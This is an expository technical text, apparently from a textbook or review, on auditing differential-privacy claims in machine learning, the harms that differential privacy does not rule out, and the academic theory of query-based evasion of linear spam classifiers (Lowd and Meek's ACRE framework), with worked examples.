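The hypothesis-test limit on attackers, TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, also works in reverse:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

An auditor attacks a training algorithm, measures the two rates and uses them to calculate a lower bound on the true ε. If this bound exceeds the developer's claimed ε, the proof or the software is wrong.

The rates are measured over a limited number of trials, so they are affected by chance. One true positive and no false positives would imply an infinite ε. Auditors therefore compute Clopper–Pearson confidence limits for each rate, then calculate ε from the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR.

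Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a variant of DP-SGD called Backpropagation Clipping. Its developers claimed 98.9% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a privacy parameter about thirty times better than the state of the art. The audit went as follows:

1. The auditors took an image from the test set, gave it a wrong label and put a checkerboard pattern in its corner. Auditors call such a planted record a canary.
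2. They used preliminary runs to choose the most exposed image and the best loss threshold, 2.64. They then discarded those models, so that the choices could not bias the result.
3. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST with the canary and 100,000 without it.
4. The loss on the canary fell below the threshold in 4,922 of the models that had trained on it and 174 of those that hadn't.
5. The confidence limits put the TPR above 4.491% and the FPR below 0.274%.
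6. The implied ε is at least ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274), or about 2.8.

If the true ε were lower than this, the chance of a result this extreme would be under one in ten billion. Using the raw rates instead of the confidence limits would have given an ε of 3.3, about half a unit higher. At the claimed ε of 0.21, an attacker with an FPR of 0.274% could have a TPR of at most 0.34%. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

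An audit can refute a claimed ε but never confirm it, because a better attack may exist. The number of trials also limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can establish. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, calculate that with 500 models on each side, even an attack that makes no errors can show with 99% confidence only that ε is at least 4.54.

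### From thousands of training runs to one

Clipping limits how much a record can change the weights, so Jagielski and colleagues designed canaries that change them in the direction in which the data vary least, where even a small change is noticeable. Their lower bounds on ε for DP-SGD were about ten times higher than those from earlier attacks, but still up to about ten times below the proved ε.

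In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) gave the attacker progressively more power. On MNIST, with a proved ε of 2, the measured ε matched the proved value when the attacker could see every training step, insert gradients and choose the whole dataset. Better accounting therefore cannot lower ε much further unless it assumes a weaker attacker.

That result needed an artificial dataset and thousands of training runs. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, managed with ordinary data and two runs by treating every step as a trial. At each step, they computed one noisy gradient sum with a canary gradient and one without, and measured how far each pointed in the canary's direction. The measurements form two bell curves of equal width, separated by some number μ of standard deviations. Because the auditor knows the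 shape of the curves, any pair of error rates determines μ:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(1 − TPR)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. An attack with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 16% gives μ = 1, which corresponds to an ε of 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The direct formula gives only 1.1 for the same attack because it does not account for lower false-positive rates. In one test, 1,000 observations were enough for a tight estimate that had previously taken 100 million. On CIFAR-10, the method measured an ε of 3.7 where the proved value was 4, and 7.1 where it was 8.

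Two training runs are still too many for a very large model. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) prepare many canaries and toss a coin for each to decide whether to include it. They train once, then guess the result of each toss, skipping the canaries they are unsure about. If δ is negligible, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and they prove that the total number of right guesses is limited almost as if every canary had its own training run. An auditor who gets 800 of 1,000 guesses right can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.16. On CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues' audit gave a lower bound of 1.8 on ε, compared with a proved upper bound of 4.

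Later one-run audits are tighter. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) uses the shape of the score distribution and reaches 63% to 84% of the proved limit when the auditor can see every step. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) covers models that are already public, when it is too late to randomise which examples are used in training. The auditor compares known members of the training set with known non-members and has to correct for other differences between them, such as the age of the texts. As in an observational medical study, the result depends on how good the correction is.

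### Whether a small measured ε justifies a large proved one

At ε = 8, an attacker's true-positive rate can be almost 3,000 times the false-positive rate, yet developers often accept such values because smaller ones reduce accuracy too much. They usually argue that the proof assumes an unrealistically powerful attacker. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues noted that some researchers had suggested language models might be safe in practice at ε = 100,000.

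The measured values depend heavily on the attacker's powers. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, including those from *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026).

| Audit | What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls | Proved ε | Measured ε |
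|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Every step | One gradient per step | 8 | 7.1 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | Final model | One image | 8 | 1.6 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Final model | One record and the starting weights | 10 | 5.0 |
| Modi and colleagues | Final model | One image | 10 | 2.9 |

The figure of 1.6 is the best evidence that the proof overestimates privacy loss in practice. The attack behind it was reasonably strong, since similar final-model audits measured an ε of at least 23 when Nasr and colleagues kept the clipping but removed the noise. The noise had evidently hidden most of what the attack could otherwise detect.

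Annamalai and De Cristofaro's result supports the opposite reading, that known attacks are weak. They also looked only at the final model, but they chose starting weights that made the canary easier to detect, which the proof allows. They measured an ε of 5.0 on CIFAR-10 and 6.5 on MNIST, and about 7 on both when they trained on only 1,000 records. Developers who draw the starting weights at random don't face this attack, though those who fine-tune a model downloaded from a stranger might.

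It is also unclear how much hiding the intermediate steps protects privacy. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues found that the final model alone was almost as useful to the attacker as all the earlier ones. But in their 2023 tests, an attacker who saw every step got close to the proved ε on one type of network, even when planting an image instead of a gradient. They caution that random batch sampling also makes final-model audits look weaker. In federated learning, where many devices jointly train a model, participants may well see the intermediate updates. A developer who trains in-house can keep them secret, but standard accounting for neural networks gives the same ε either way.

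Modi and colleagues showed that the measured ε can easily change while the proved ε stays the same. After each pass through the data, they dropped the five examples in each class whose gradients had the largest single coordinate, which eventually removed about 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The size of an example's largest coordinate depends only on that example and the already private model, so the filter doesn't weaken the proof. In six tests with planted images at a proved ε of 10, the measured ε was between 0.5 and 3.5 without the filter. With the filter, it was zero in four tests, 0.07 in one and 0.69 in the other, and test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

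Modi and colleagues allow that the real leakage may be far below the proved limit, or that current audits may fail to detect some of it. The filter removes conspicuous examples, and canaries are designed to be conspicuous, so the near-zero results are better evidence about canaries than about ordinary records. However, the researchers found no other examples that became comparably exposed.

Defences without proofs warrant caution. HAMP, for example, hides how confident a model is in its answers, but an attack that uses only the predicted labels bypasses it. Modi and colleagues found that this attack identified 28.5% of the planted members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Values measured in audits can also be too high. Modi and colleagues point out that many "tight" audits choose the threshold using the same models on which they count errors, or assume without proof that scores are bell-shaped.

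Jagielski and colleagues compare auditing to cryptanalysis, where failed attacks build some confidence in a cipher but never prove it secure. This is a reason to rely on the proved ε when a developer publishes a model's weights, because attackers can keep copies and try methods invented later, and the developer cannot add noise to those copies.

### When the software does not match the proof

The most widespread mismatch is in how training software forms batches. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which each example enters each batch independently. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) reports that leading implementations often shuffle the data and cut it into batches instead, because this is faster, and that the stated ε is still the one calculated for Poisson sampling.

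With batches of 1% of the data, Poisson sampling leaves any given record out of all 100 batches about 37% of the time. Shuffling uses every record exactly once per pass, so an attacker knows that Alice's record, if it is in the data, affected one of the batches. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) proved that shuffling can give substantially weaker privacy than Poisson sampling, including over several passes. They also showed how to do Poisson sampling on very large datasets by spreading the work over many machines. Developers can instead use a different batching scheme that has its own privacy proof.

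Computer arithmetic causes a less obvious failure. The proofs assume that noise can take any real value, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so a noise generator can't produce some values. Suppose a generator can produce only multiples of 0.002, and the true answer is either 5.000 or 5.001. If the published answer is 5.004, the noise was either 0.004 or 0.003. Since 0.003 is impossible, the attacker knows that the true answer was 5.000, and no finite ε bounds the leak.

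Mironov discovered this problem in 2012 for Laplace noise, and *Are We There Yet* (2021) extended the attack to common generators of Gaussian noise. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) describes how to fix the problem by using discrete versions of both distributions. If the true answers and the noise lie on the same grid, every published value is possible under either answer.

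Other failures are ordinary programming mistakes. In Backpropagation Clipping, the noise was too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. The software averaged the loss over the batch, so each example's gradient was already divided by 4,096 before clipping. The developers then divided the sensitivity by 4,096 again. They accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other software. They recommend a simple check that the length of a batch's gradient never exceeds the batch size times the claimed sensitivity.

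In 2023, Nasr and colleagues planted errors in a DP-SGD program with a claimed ε of 1.27 to see which ones an audit would detect. When the program clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient, they measured an ε above 35. They also detected a faulty generator that could produce only 100 different noise vectors. A similar error had occurred in practice, when an official example for JAX, Google's machine-learning software, reused random seeds for different parts of a model. When they made the noise slightly too small, they detected the error at a true ε of 1.57, while older methods missed it even at 2.17. However, they tested only single steps, and they warn that such tests would probably miss biased batch sampling.

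Audits that look only at inputs and outputs also do little to help find the faulty line of code. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) notes that modern private algorithms chain together many different components and proposes "grey-box" audits, which use some knowledge of the program's internals to locate the fault.

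## Harms that differential privacy does not rule out

Suppose an audit finds no faults and a model's stated ε is correct. It is tempting to conclude that the model is safe against privacy attacks. When NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, finalised its guidelines on differential privacy in March 2025, it gave the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. That conclusion needs more than a correct proof. It also needs five premises:

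1. The unit that the guarantee protects matches the person who could be harmed.
2. People come to harm only through their own records.
3. ε is small enough to mean something.
4. The accounting includes every use of the data.
5. Data that the developer treats as public need no protection.

### Messages, mailboxes and secrets

Suppose a provider trains a filter at ε = 0.1 per message, and Bob has 50 messages in the training data. By group privacy, the bound for his whole mailbox weakens to ε = 5, which allows a detection rate of up to 99.3% at 1% false positives. The provider can still truthfully advertise ε = 0.1, although that figure applies only to single messages.

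Differential privacy that protects each record separately can still reveal facts about a person who contributes many records. NIST's 2023 draft of the guidelines gives the example of a coffee stand that sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. Suppose the stand publishes the total with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 per sale, which has a standard deviation of about 14. Someone who knows about the other 22 sales can subtract them and learn that the customer bought roughly 610. The guarantee only makes it hard to tell 610 from 611. Similarly, protecting each taxi trip does not hide where a passenger lives, because the same address recurs across trips.

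The draft recommends protecting all of a person's data by default. The usual method is to cap how many records each person contributes and increase the noise in proportion to the cap. With a cap of ten lattes per customer, the stand would need ten times as much noise, and its total would leave out 600 real sales.

Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 specialists in differential privacy for *We Need a Standard*, and seven said that people often overlook which unit a guarantee protects. One said that companies may claim to protect users when they only protect devices, which doubles the effective ε for someone with a phone and a laptop.

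Even a guarantee for whole mailboxes can fail to protect someone whom other people write about. Suppose Alice is ill and 40 colleagues mention it in their mail. At ε = 0.5 per mailbox, the 40 mailboxes together have an ε of 20, so the guarantee does little to stop a language model from learning and repeating that she is ill. Removing Alice's mailbox would not help if she never wrote about her illness. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) make the same point in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* about language models trained with a guarantee for each sentence. They consider such a guarantee insufficient unless the developer first finds and removes repeated references to the same secret.

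Some guarantees cover only part of a record. Label differential privacy protects the label a model learns to predict, such as whether a patient has a disease, and treats the patient's other details as public. Cyffers calls the small ε values reported under this definition deeply misleading. If the model is accurate, the supposedly public details are enough to reveal whether the patient has the disease.

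### What other people's records reveal

An insurer that raises Alice's premium after reading a study of smokers would charge her about the same if the study had left out her data. If the study included 2,000 smokers and found that 15% developed lung cancer, leaving Alice out would have changed that figure by less than 0.05 percentage points.

The statistician Tore Dalenius's broader idea of disclosure included learning something sensitive about a person with high but not total certainty. NIST's draft reports that it is generally impossible to prevent such disclosure while still using statistics to gain scientific knowledge. For example, preventing an insurer from learning anything about smokers from a release would also prevent doctors from learning about them.

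That reply is less reassuring when the correlation involves only a few people. In 2011, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala objected that differential privacy can fail to hide a fact about one person when other people's records are closely tied to it. Suppose a disease infects either everyone in Alice's household of five or nobody, and a clinic publishes the number of cases at her address with Laplace noise at ε = 1. An attacker who considers both outcomes equally likely only has to distinguish 0 from 5, and will guess correctly whether Alice is infected 96% of the time. If Alice's infection were unrelated to the others', an attacker who knew their results would have to distinguish two counts that differ by 1, and would be right only 70% of the time.

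*Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (Machanavajjhala, 2012) summarises the theorem behind the objection. No method can guarantee privacy and also be of any use unless it makes assumptions about how the data arose and what the attacker already knows.

Some researchers said that differential privacy assumes independent records. Frank McSherry, one of its inventors, replied that only other, stronger guarantees need this assumption. He was commenting on *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, a Princeton CITP blog post that introduced a modified definition of differential privacy.

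The household example supports McSherry's argument. If Alice withdraws her record, the attacker still distinguishes a count of 0 from a count of 4 correctly 93% of the time, so her own record adds only about three percentage points. But Alice is still exposed, and medical researchers don't need to know about her particular household in the way they need to know about smoking. The clinic could treat each household as one record, but this would require five times as much noise. Kifer and Machanavajjhala later proposed a framework called Pufferfish, in which the provider specifies the correlations to guard against, so the protection depends on the provider specifying the right ones.

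A model can also be used to infer things about people. Cyffers points out that the same conversations could be used to train a model to predict the next word or to predict whether a speaker has a mental illness. An accurate illness predictor can expose anyone whose messages are fed into it, including people who were never in its training data. No choice of ε prevents this, because the model is designed to reveal the illness.

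### The ε that organisations choose

The draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, final version 2025) says that ε ≤ 1 is a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases, but that many deployments use values between 1 and 20. It adds that values near 20 sometimes, but not always, protect people in practice.

*What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, a post on the blog Ted is writing things, calculates that at ε = 7 an attacker's suspicion can rise from 10% to more than 99%. The table gives the results of the same calculation, which ignores δ, for some recommended and actual values of ε.

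| ε | Where the value comes from | A 10% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conservative limit in NIST's draft | 23% |
| 2 | VaultGemma, per sequence of 1,024 tokens | 45% |
| 4 | Upper limit that five of Dibia and colleagues' experts called common or ideal | 86% |
| 8.9 | Google's Spanish keyboard model | 99.9% |
| 16 | Apple's first deployment, per day | 99.9999% |

Specialists disagree about larger values of epsilon. One specialist interviewed by Dibia and colleagues said that anything above 10 is "basically no privacy", while another would accept up to 20 for high-dimensional data. Many audits measure low leakage, which gives some support to accepting larger values.

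*Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that ε varies more widely in industry than in academic research, and that companies disclose too little about their settings. Published values of ε can also be hard to compare. In an example from NIST's draft, a single guarantee, stated in a variant of differential privacy, converts to either ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² or ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. The first ε is lower only because its δ is far too large.

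The reported ε also depends on whom people are expected to trust. Suppose 100 people train a model together, and each adds noise to their own updates before sending them to a server. According to Cyffers, the same computation and noise that give an ε of 10 against a curious server give roughly 1 against someone who sees only the combined result.

Cyffers argues that the difficulty of choosing ε is no reason to reject differential privacy, because privacy risk is hard to estimate by any method, and methods without an ε often leave it unmeasured. On this view, the order of magnitude of ε and what it covers matter more than its exact value. This is a good reason to prefer differential privacy to an unproven defence, but it doesn't make an ε of 16 protective. Cyffers suggests that developers who can't lower ε should not claim full privacy.

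### Uses of the data that the accounting leaves out

Apple advertised an ε of 1, but Cyffers recounts that its system allowed a total ε of 16 per day and reset that total each day. An attacker can combine data from different days because it comes from the same person. By simple addition, a week of full use brings the total ε to 112.

The privacy accounting can also omit less obvious releases, such as test results. Suppose a provider tests a private filter on 1,000 of its users' messages and announces that it classified exactly 943 correctly. Someone who knows 999 of those messages and their true labels can run the filter on them, count the correct answers, and work out whether the filter classified the last message correctly. Announcing the exact count is not differentially private for any finite ε, even if the filter's own ε is tiny.

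Tuning also adds to the privacy loss. If the provider trains 20 versions at ε = 1 each and publishes the one with the best score, the ε values add up to 20, and the choice uses the test messages without privacy protection. Chaudhuri and colleagues' private method for choosing settings avoids this, but many developers cannot spare the data it needs.

Differentially private training does not protect text that enters a prompt at run time. Suppose Bob asks an office assistant built on a privately trained language model why a project is late. The software finds an email from Alice, adds it to the prompt, and produces an answer that mentions her diagnosis. This disclosure doesn't violate the guarantee, which covers only the training data.

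Tramèr and colleagues stress that differential privacy does not control who sees data during training or use. In 2022, the language models that researchers were fine-tuning with differential privacy were 100 to 10,000 times larger than MobileBERT, a model designed for phones. Users would have had to send their text to a company's servers, giving up some of their own privacy to use a model whose training data was protected. Small models have since improved, which eases the problem. The original records also need ordinary security, because a breach that leaks them nullifies the guarantee, as NIST warns in its draft.

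### Training on public data first

Private fine-tuning usually starts from a model trained on web data without differential privacy, and this pretraining can greatly improve accuracy. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues report a best accuracy of 39.4% at ε = 8 for private training from scratch. A model first trained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

When a model is pretrained on public web data and then fine-tuned on private data with differential privacy, the guarantee covers only the private data. The main objection in "Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining" is that "public" here means only that the developer could get the data. The paper imagines a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' chats at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. A user called Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone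 number, and the model completes it correctly. The company explains that the number came from the web data, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 can produce his number, which he once included in a report to the government. GPT-2's training data also contained a long chat about sensitive political topics, whose participants probably did not know that anyone had published it.

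A model can do harm by spreading public information far beyond its original setting. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to doxing, where someone gathers a person's scattered details and posts them in one place, which hurts the person even if every detail was already public. They are answering the objection that the leak happened when somebody put the information online, not when a model trained on it. It would help if companies explained more clearly what the guarantee covers, but people already struggle to understand differential privacy when it applies to all the data, and a clearer explanation would still not protect Peter W.

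The gain in accuracy may also be smaller on sensitive data than the usual tests suggest. These tests often use CIFAR-10 as the "private" dataset and ImageNet as the "public" one, but every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on web images, classified 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without training on it, which amounts to ε = 0 for that dataset. Cyffers regards such overlap as a way of gaming the measure, and argues that private data duplicated in the public set should count towards ε.

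Later results on medical images are more encouraging. Tramèr and colleagues cite 2023 work in which public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning came close to the best non-private accuracy on chest X-rays. They note that this work did not include a model trained privately from scratch, so it is unclear how much the public data helped.

Developers could instead pretrain only on carefully selected data, ask for consent, or pretrain with differential privacy. VaultGemma uses the last approach, but a phone number that appears on many web pages would still have much weaker protection than one that appears on a single page.

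### Copying and wrong predictions

Differential privacy is not designed to protect the model itself. A rival can send a differentially private classifier many inputs, record the labels and train a copy on them, and the provider may lose its business as a result. The people in the original training data lose no further privacy, because the copy is made by further processing the private model's output and so has the same guarantee.

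Differential privacy does not require correct predictions. A spam filter that lets every message through has ε = 0 because its behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's data, but it stops no spam. NIST's draft warns that some private methods create or magnify bias. If a provider publishes the weights of a differentially private filter, spammers can use them to evade it.

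## Minimal-cost evasion and the case of linear classifiers

A spammer who doesn't know a filter's weights has to search by trial and error for a low-cost message that gets past it. For linear filters, Lowd and Meek proved that this search can find a message whose cost is within any chosen percentage of the minimum if the features can take any value. If the features are yes-or-no and every change has the same cost, the search can get within a factor of two of the minimum.

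### The cost of a changed message

Let *s* be the message the spammer would most like to send, described by its feature values s₁, s₂ and so on. Lowd and Meek define the cost of sending some other message *x* as

cost(x) = Σ cᵢ × |xᵢ − sᵢ|

where cᵢ is the price of changing feature *i* by one unit. If every price is 1, the cost function is uniform, and with yes-or-no features it simply counts changes. A feature that the spammer can't alter has an infinite price, so the search leaves it out.

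A spammer with a limited number of tests can seldom achieve the minimal adversarial cost (MAC) exactly, so the theory allows a tolerance τ. A τ-IMAC is a negative instance that costs at most (1 + τ) times the MAC. If the MAC is $20 in lost sales and τ is 0.1, any message that gets through at a cost of $22 or less is a τ-IMAC.

This tolerance is multiplicative. An additive tolerance would instead accept any message that costs at most a fixed amount more than the MAC. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, compare the two and prefer the multiplicative one because it has no units. If the spammer counts in cents, the MAC becomes 2,000 and a 10% tolerance allows 2,200, which covers the same messages as before. An additive tolerance of 5 allows $25 if the spammer counts in dollars but only $20.05 if in cents. Changing the unit could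 therefore make a theorem about additive tolerance true or false. Nelson and colleagues also deduce that if no efficient search can get within some small percentage of the MAC, no efficient search can guarantee any fixed additive tolerance either, because a change of units can make that tolerance arbitrarily strict.

Additive tolerance has the advantage of being unaffected by fixed charges. If sending any message costs an extra $80, the MAC rises to $100, and a 10% multiplicative tolerance lets the spammer lose $30 of sales instead of $22. Multiplicative tolerance also makes sense only if the MAC is above zero.

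### Finding one message and learning the whole filter

Lowd and Meek called the spammer's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. A family of classifiers is ACRE learnable under a family of cost functions if some algorithm, given one positive and one negative instance, always finds a negative instance of minimal cost using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the description lengths of the classifier and the two instances. If the algorithm only guarantees a cost within a factor *k* of the minimum, the family is ACRE *k*-learnable, so finding a τ-IMAC corresponds to *k* = 1 + τ.

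The length of the classifier's description matters because weights with more digits take longer to measure. Nelson and colleagues dropped it from their definition because some classifiers have no natural description length. They use the number of features and the number of binary search steps instead.

Learning theorists had long studied how to use membership queries to learn a whole classifier, with the goal of predicting labels correctly on inputs drawn from some distribution. The spammer needs only one good message and can remain ignorant about most of the filter. In Nelson and colleagues' terms, the spammer can stop as soon as one message is a τ-IMAC for every filter consistent with the answers so far, even if many such filters remain. Learning the boundary of a general convex set can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, whereas evasion can take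 far fewer.

For linear classifiers the gap is much smaller, because queries are so effective for learning them. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares two learners of linear classifiers with two features. One can request labels only for a fixed collection of examples, and the other can request a label for any input it makes up. To halve its error, the first learner may need twice as many labels, while the second needs only a constant number more. If the examples lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so the first learner may have to check them all. The second learner can test points off the circle and home in on the line by binary search. A spammer who can compose any message can query a filter in the same way.

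The two starting instances also spare the spammer a potentially long search for an example of each class. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) gives a method for learning linear classifiers when inputs follow a bell curve in every direction and some labels may be wrong. Part of its query count grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Another part, used only to find examples of the rarer class, can reach 1/*p*, where *p* is that class's share of inputs. A learner who already has a few random examples can skip this second part. The spammer can use any ordinary email that got through the filter as the negative instance.

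### One filter, two cost functions

If every message costs the same, the spammer needs no queries at all, because the negative instance in hand is already optimal.

With a different cost function, the same starting point can be useless. Lowd and Meek consider a filter that lets through only two combinations of features. Suppose it checks for 100 words and passes a message only if it contains all 100 or exactly the 25 in a secret set. The spammer's ideal message contains none of the words, each added word costs 1, and the spammer knows that the message with all 100 passes. The MAC is 25, so the known message costs four times the minimum. To improve on it, the spammer has to guess the secret set. There are about 2.4 × 10²³ sets of 25 words, and each failed query rules out only one. At a billion queries a second, trying them all would take almost eight million years.

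This filter has a short formula, since it only has to list two messages. Yet no efficient search can find the lower-cost one, even with a tolerance of up to a factor of four. Boolean formulas in general are therefore not ACRE learnable under most cost functions of interest. This result offers a mail provider little practical protection, because a filter that passes only two combinations of words would also block nearly all legitimate mail.

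Some simpler formulas offer no protection under any cost function. Suppose a filter flags messages that contain "cheap" and "pills" but not "meeting". Starting from a flagged message, the spammer adds or removes one word at a time, restoring the message after each test. The label changes for exactly those three words, so the spammer can learn the whole rule for a 100-word vocabulary in 100 queries. The spammer can then compute the lowest-cost message for any cost function without further queries.

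Lowd and Meek extend this to filters that flag a message if it contains every word in any one of several groups of up to *k* words. The number of queries needed to learn such a filter grows as the *k*th power of the number of words. With 1,000 words and *k* = 3, there are about 166 million possible groups of three to test. Finding the minimal-cost message may then take a great deal of computation, but ACRE learnability limits only the number of queries.

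### Linear filters with continuous features

When the features can take any value, the cheapest way past a linear filter is to change only one of them.

To see why, suppose the ideal message scores 4 points above the threshold. Changing feature *i* by one unit can lower the score by |wᵢ| points, where wᵢ is the feature's weight, at a cost of cᵢ. The score therefore falls by |wᵢ|/cᵢ points per unit of cost. The spammer only needs to find the feature with the highest ratio and change it until the message gets through, since changing any other feature would lower the score less for the same cost.

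Take a filter with three features: exclamation marks, links and paragraphs of ordinary text. It flags a message if

2 × marks + 4 × links − paragraphs > 5

The spammer doesn't know these numbers. The ideal message has 3 marks, 2 links and 5 paragraphs, for a score of 9. A legitimate email with 2 marks, no links and 6 paragraphs gets through. Changing a mark or a paragraph costs 1 and changing a link costs 5, and for simplicity all three features can take fractional values. Lowd and Meek's algorithm then runs as follows:

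1. The spammer turns the flagged message into the legitimate one, a feature at a time. Removing one mark leaves it flagged, with a score of 7. Removing both links as well gets it through, with a score of −1. Links therefore matter, and more of them make a message look worse.
2. The spammer keeps 2 marks and 5 paragraphs and tries different numbers of links between 0 and 2. Halving the range after each test leads to the boundary at 1.5 links.
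3. The spammer steps back by one link, to 0.5. This message is now below the threshold by exactly the weight of one link.
4. The spammer changes each other feature until the filter flags the message. That takes two more marks or four fewer paragraphs. A mark therefore weighs half as much as a link, and a paragraph weighs a quarter as much in the opposite direction.
5. The spammer divides each weight by its price, picks the feature with the highest ratio, and changes that feature in the ideal message until it gets through.

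| Feature | Change that reaches the boundary in steps 3 and 4 | Relative weight | Price per unit | Weight divided by price | Cost of evading with this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | +2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Links | +1 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Paragraphs | −4 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

Links have the largest weight but are the worst choice because removing them has a high cost. Removing two exclamation marks gets the ideal message through at a cost of 2, which is the MAC. Removing one mark and adding two paragraphs would also work, but at a cost of 3. The spammer can find this minimum from the ratios of the weights, without learning their true values of 2, 4 and −1.

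The first step takes at most one query per feature, because the label has to change somewhere between a flagged message and one that gets through. The later steps use line searches, which move along one feature in growing jumps until the label changes and then narrow the range by halving. These searches need few queries. If a change of 1 unit isn't enough and a change of 1,000 units is, seven more queries locate the boundary to within 10%, provided each query tests the geometric mean of the two current limits, beginning at about 32.

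A line search on a feature with zero weight could run forever, so the algorithm uses the costs to decide when to stop. In the example, a link has a relative weight of 1 and a cost of 5, a ratio of 0.2. A mark costs 1, so it is more efficient to change than a link only if its relative weight is above 0.2. In that case, changing it by five units in one direction or the other would reach the boundary. If neither change alters the label, the spammer can ignore marks.

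Small errors in the measured weights may lead the spammer to choose a feature that isn't the best, but its ratio will be nearly as good. Lowd and Meek conclude that linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + τ)-learnable for any τ above zero. Nelson and colleagues later found a search that needs fewer queries because it doesn't estimate the weights.

The proof assumes that the spammer can move a feature as far as necessary. If the message had to keep at least two exclamation marks, removing one would not be enough, and the 3-unit mixture would become the minimal-cost option. Real features often have such limits, since a message can't, for example, contain fewer than zero links.

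In practice, an attacker who can set the features directly needs few queries. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) reports tests of the weight-learning part of this method on logistic regression models, which are also linear. Using only labels, the method worked well with about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction at the time, so 2,050 queries would have cost about 20 cents. When a service also returned a confidence score for each label, an attacker could solve for the weights with about a fiftieth as many queries.

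The same approach works on some classifiers that are not linear in their input. A support vector machine with a polynomial kernel is linear in a finite list of features computed from the input, so an attacker who can translate between inputs and features can run the line searches on the features. This doesn't work for the Gaussian kernel, which has infinitely many features. Attackers can still train an imitation on labelled queries, and with 2,050 queries on average, the imitations agreed with the original machines on over 99% of tested inputs.

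### When features are only present or absent

Most spam filters of the time checked whether each word occurred, not how often. Line searches fail on such features because a word is either in the message or not, so the spammer can't approach the boundary gradually and measure how far away it is.

Even deciding whether a word matters, meaning that adding it changes the label of some message, can be very hard. Lowd and Meek use the term "sign witness" for two messages that differ only in that word and have different labels, because the pair shows whether the word's weight is positive or negative. They prove that deciding whether a sign witness exists is NP-complete. A proposed witness is easy to check, but an efficient way to find one would also solve many other problems that have no known efficient solution.

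The proof uses one of those problems, subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For example, if the list is 14, 23, 31 and 45 and the target is 59, the corresponding filter has a threshold of 59, four words with those numbers as weights, and a fifth word with a weight of ½. A message with the words weighing 14 and 45 scores exactly 59 and gets through, but adding the fifth word raises the score to 59.5 and the filter flags it. Every other combination of the four words scores at most 58 or at least 60, so adding the fifth word doesn't change its label. If the target and the threshold were 60, the fifth word would never change a label, because no combination adds up to exactly 60. Deciding whether the fifth word can change a label is therefore equivalent to solving the subset sum problem.

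This result concerns how much computation the spammer needs, which ACRE learnability doesn't count, so it doesn't directly show that the spammer needs many queries. But unless every NP-complete problem has an efficient solution, no attack can settle the question for every word with both few queries and little computation. Such an attack would let someone who knew the weights solve subset sum efficiently by answering the queries on their own computer.

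Fortunately for the spammer, a good message doesn't require an answer for every word. Lowd and Meek's second algorithm never estimates a weight. It starts from the legitimate email and lists every way in which that email differs from the ideal message. It then repeats two kinds of test:

1. Undo one of the changes. If the message still gets through, keep the shorter list.
2. Undo two of the changes and make one new change instead. If the message still gets through, keep the new list.

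Each success lowers the cost by 1. The algorithm stops when no test succeeds. With *n* features, there can be at most *n* successes and about *n*³ tests between successes, so the number of queries is polynomial.

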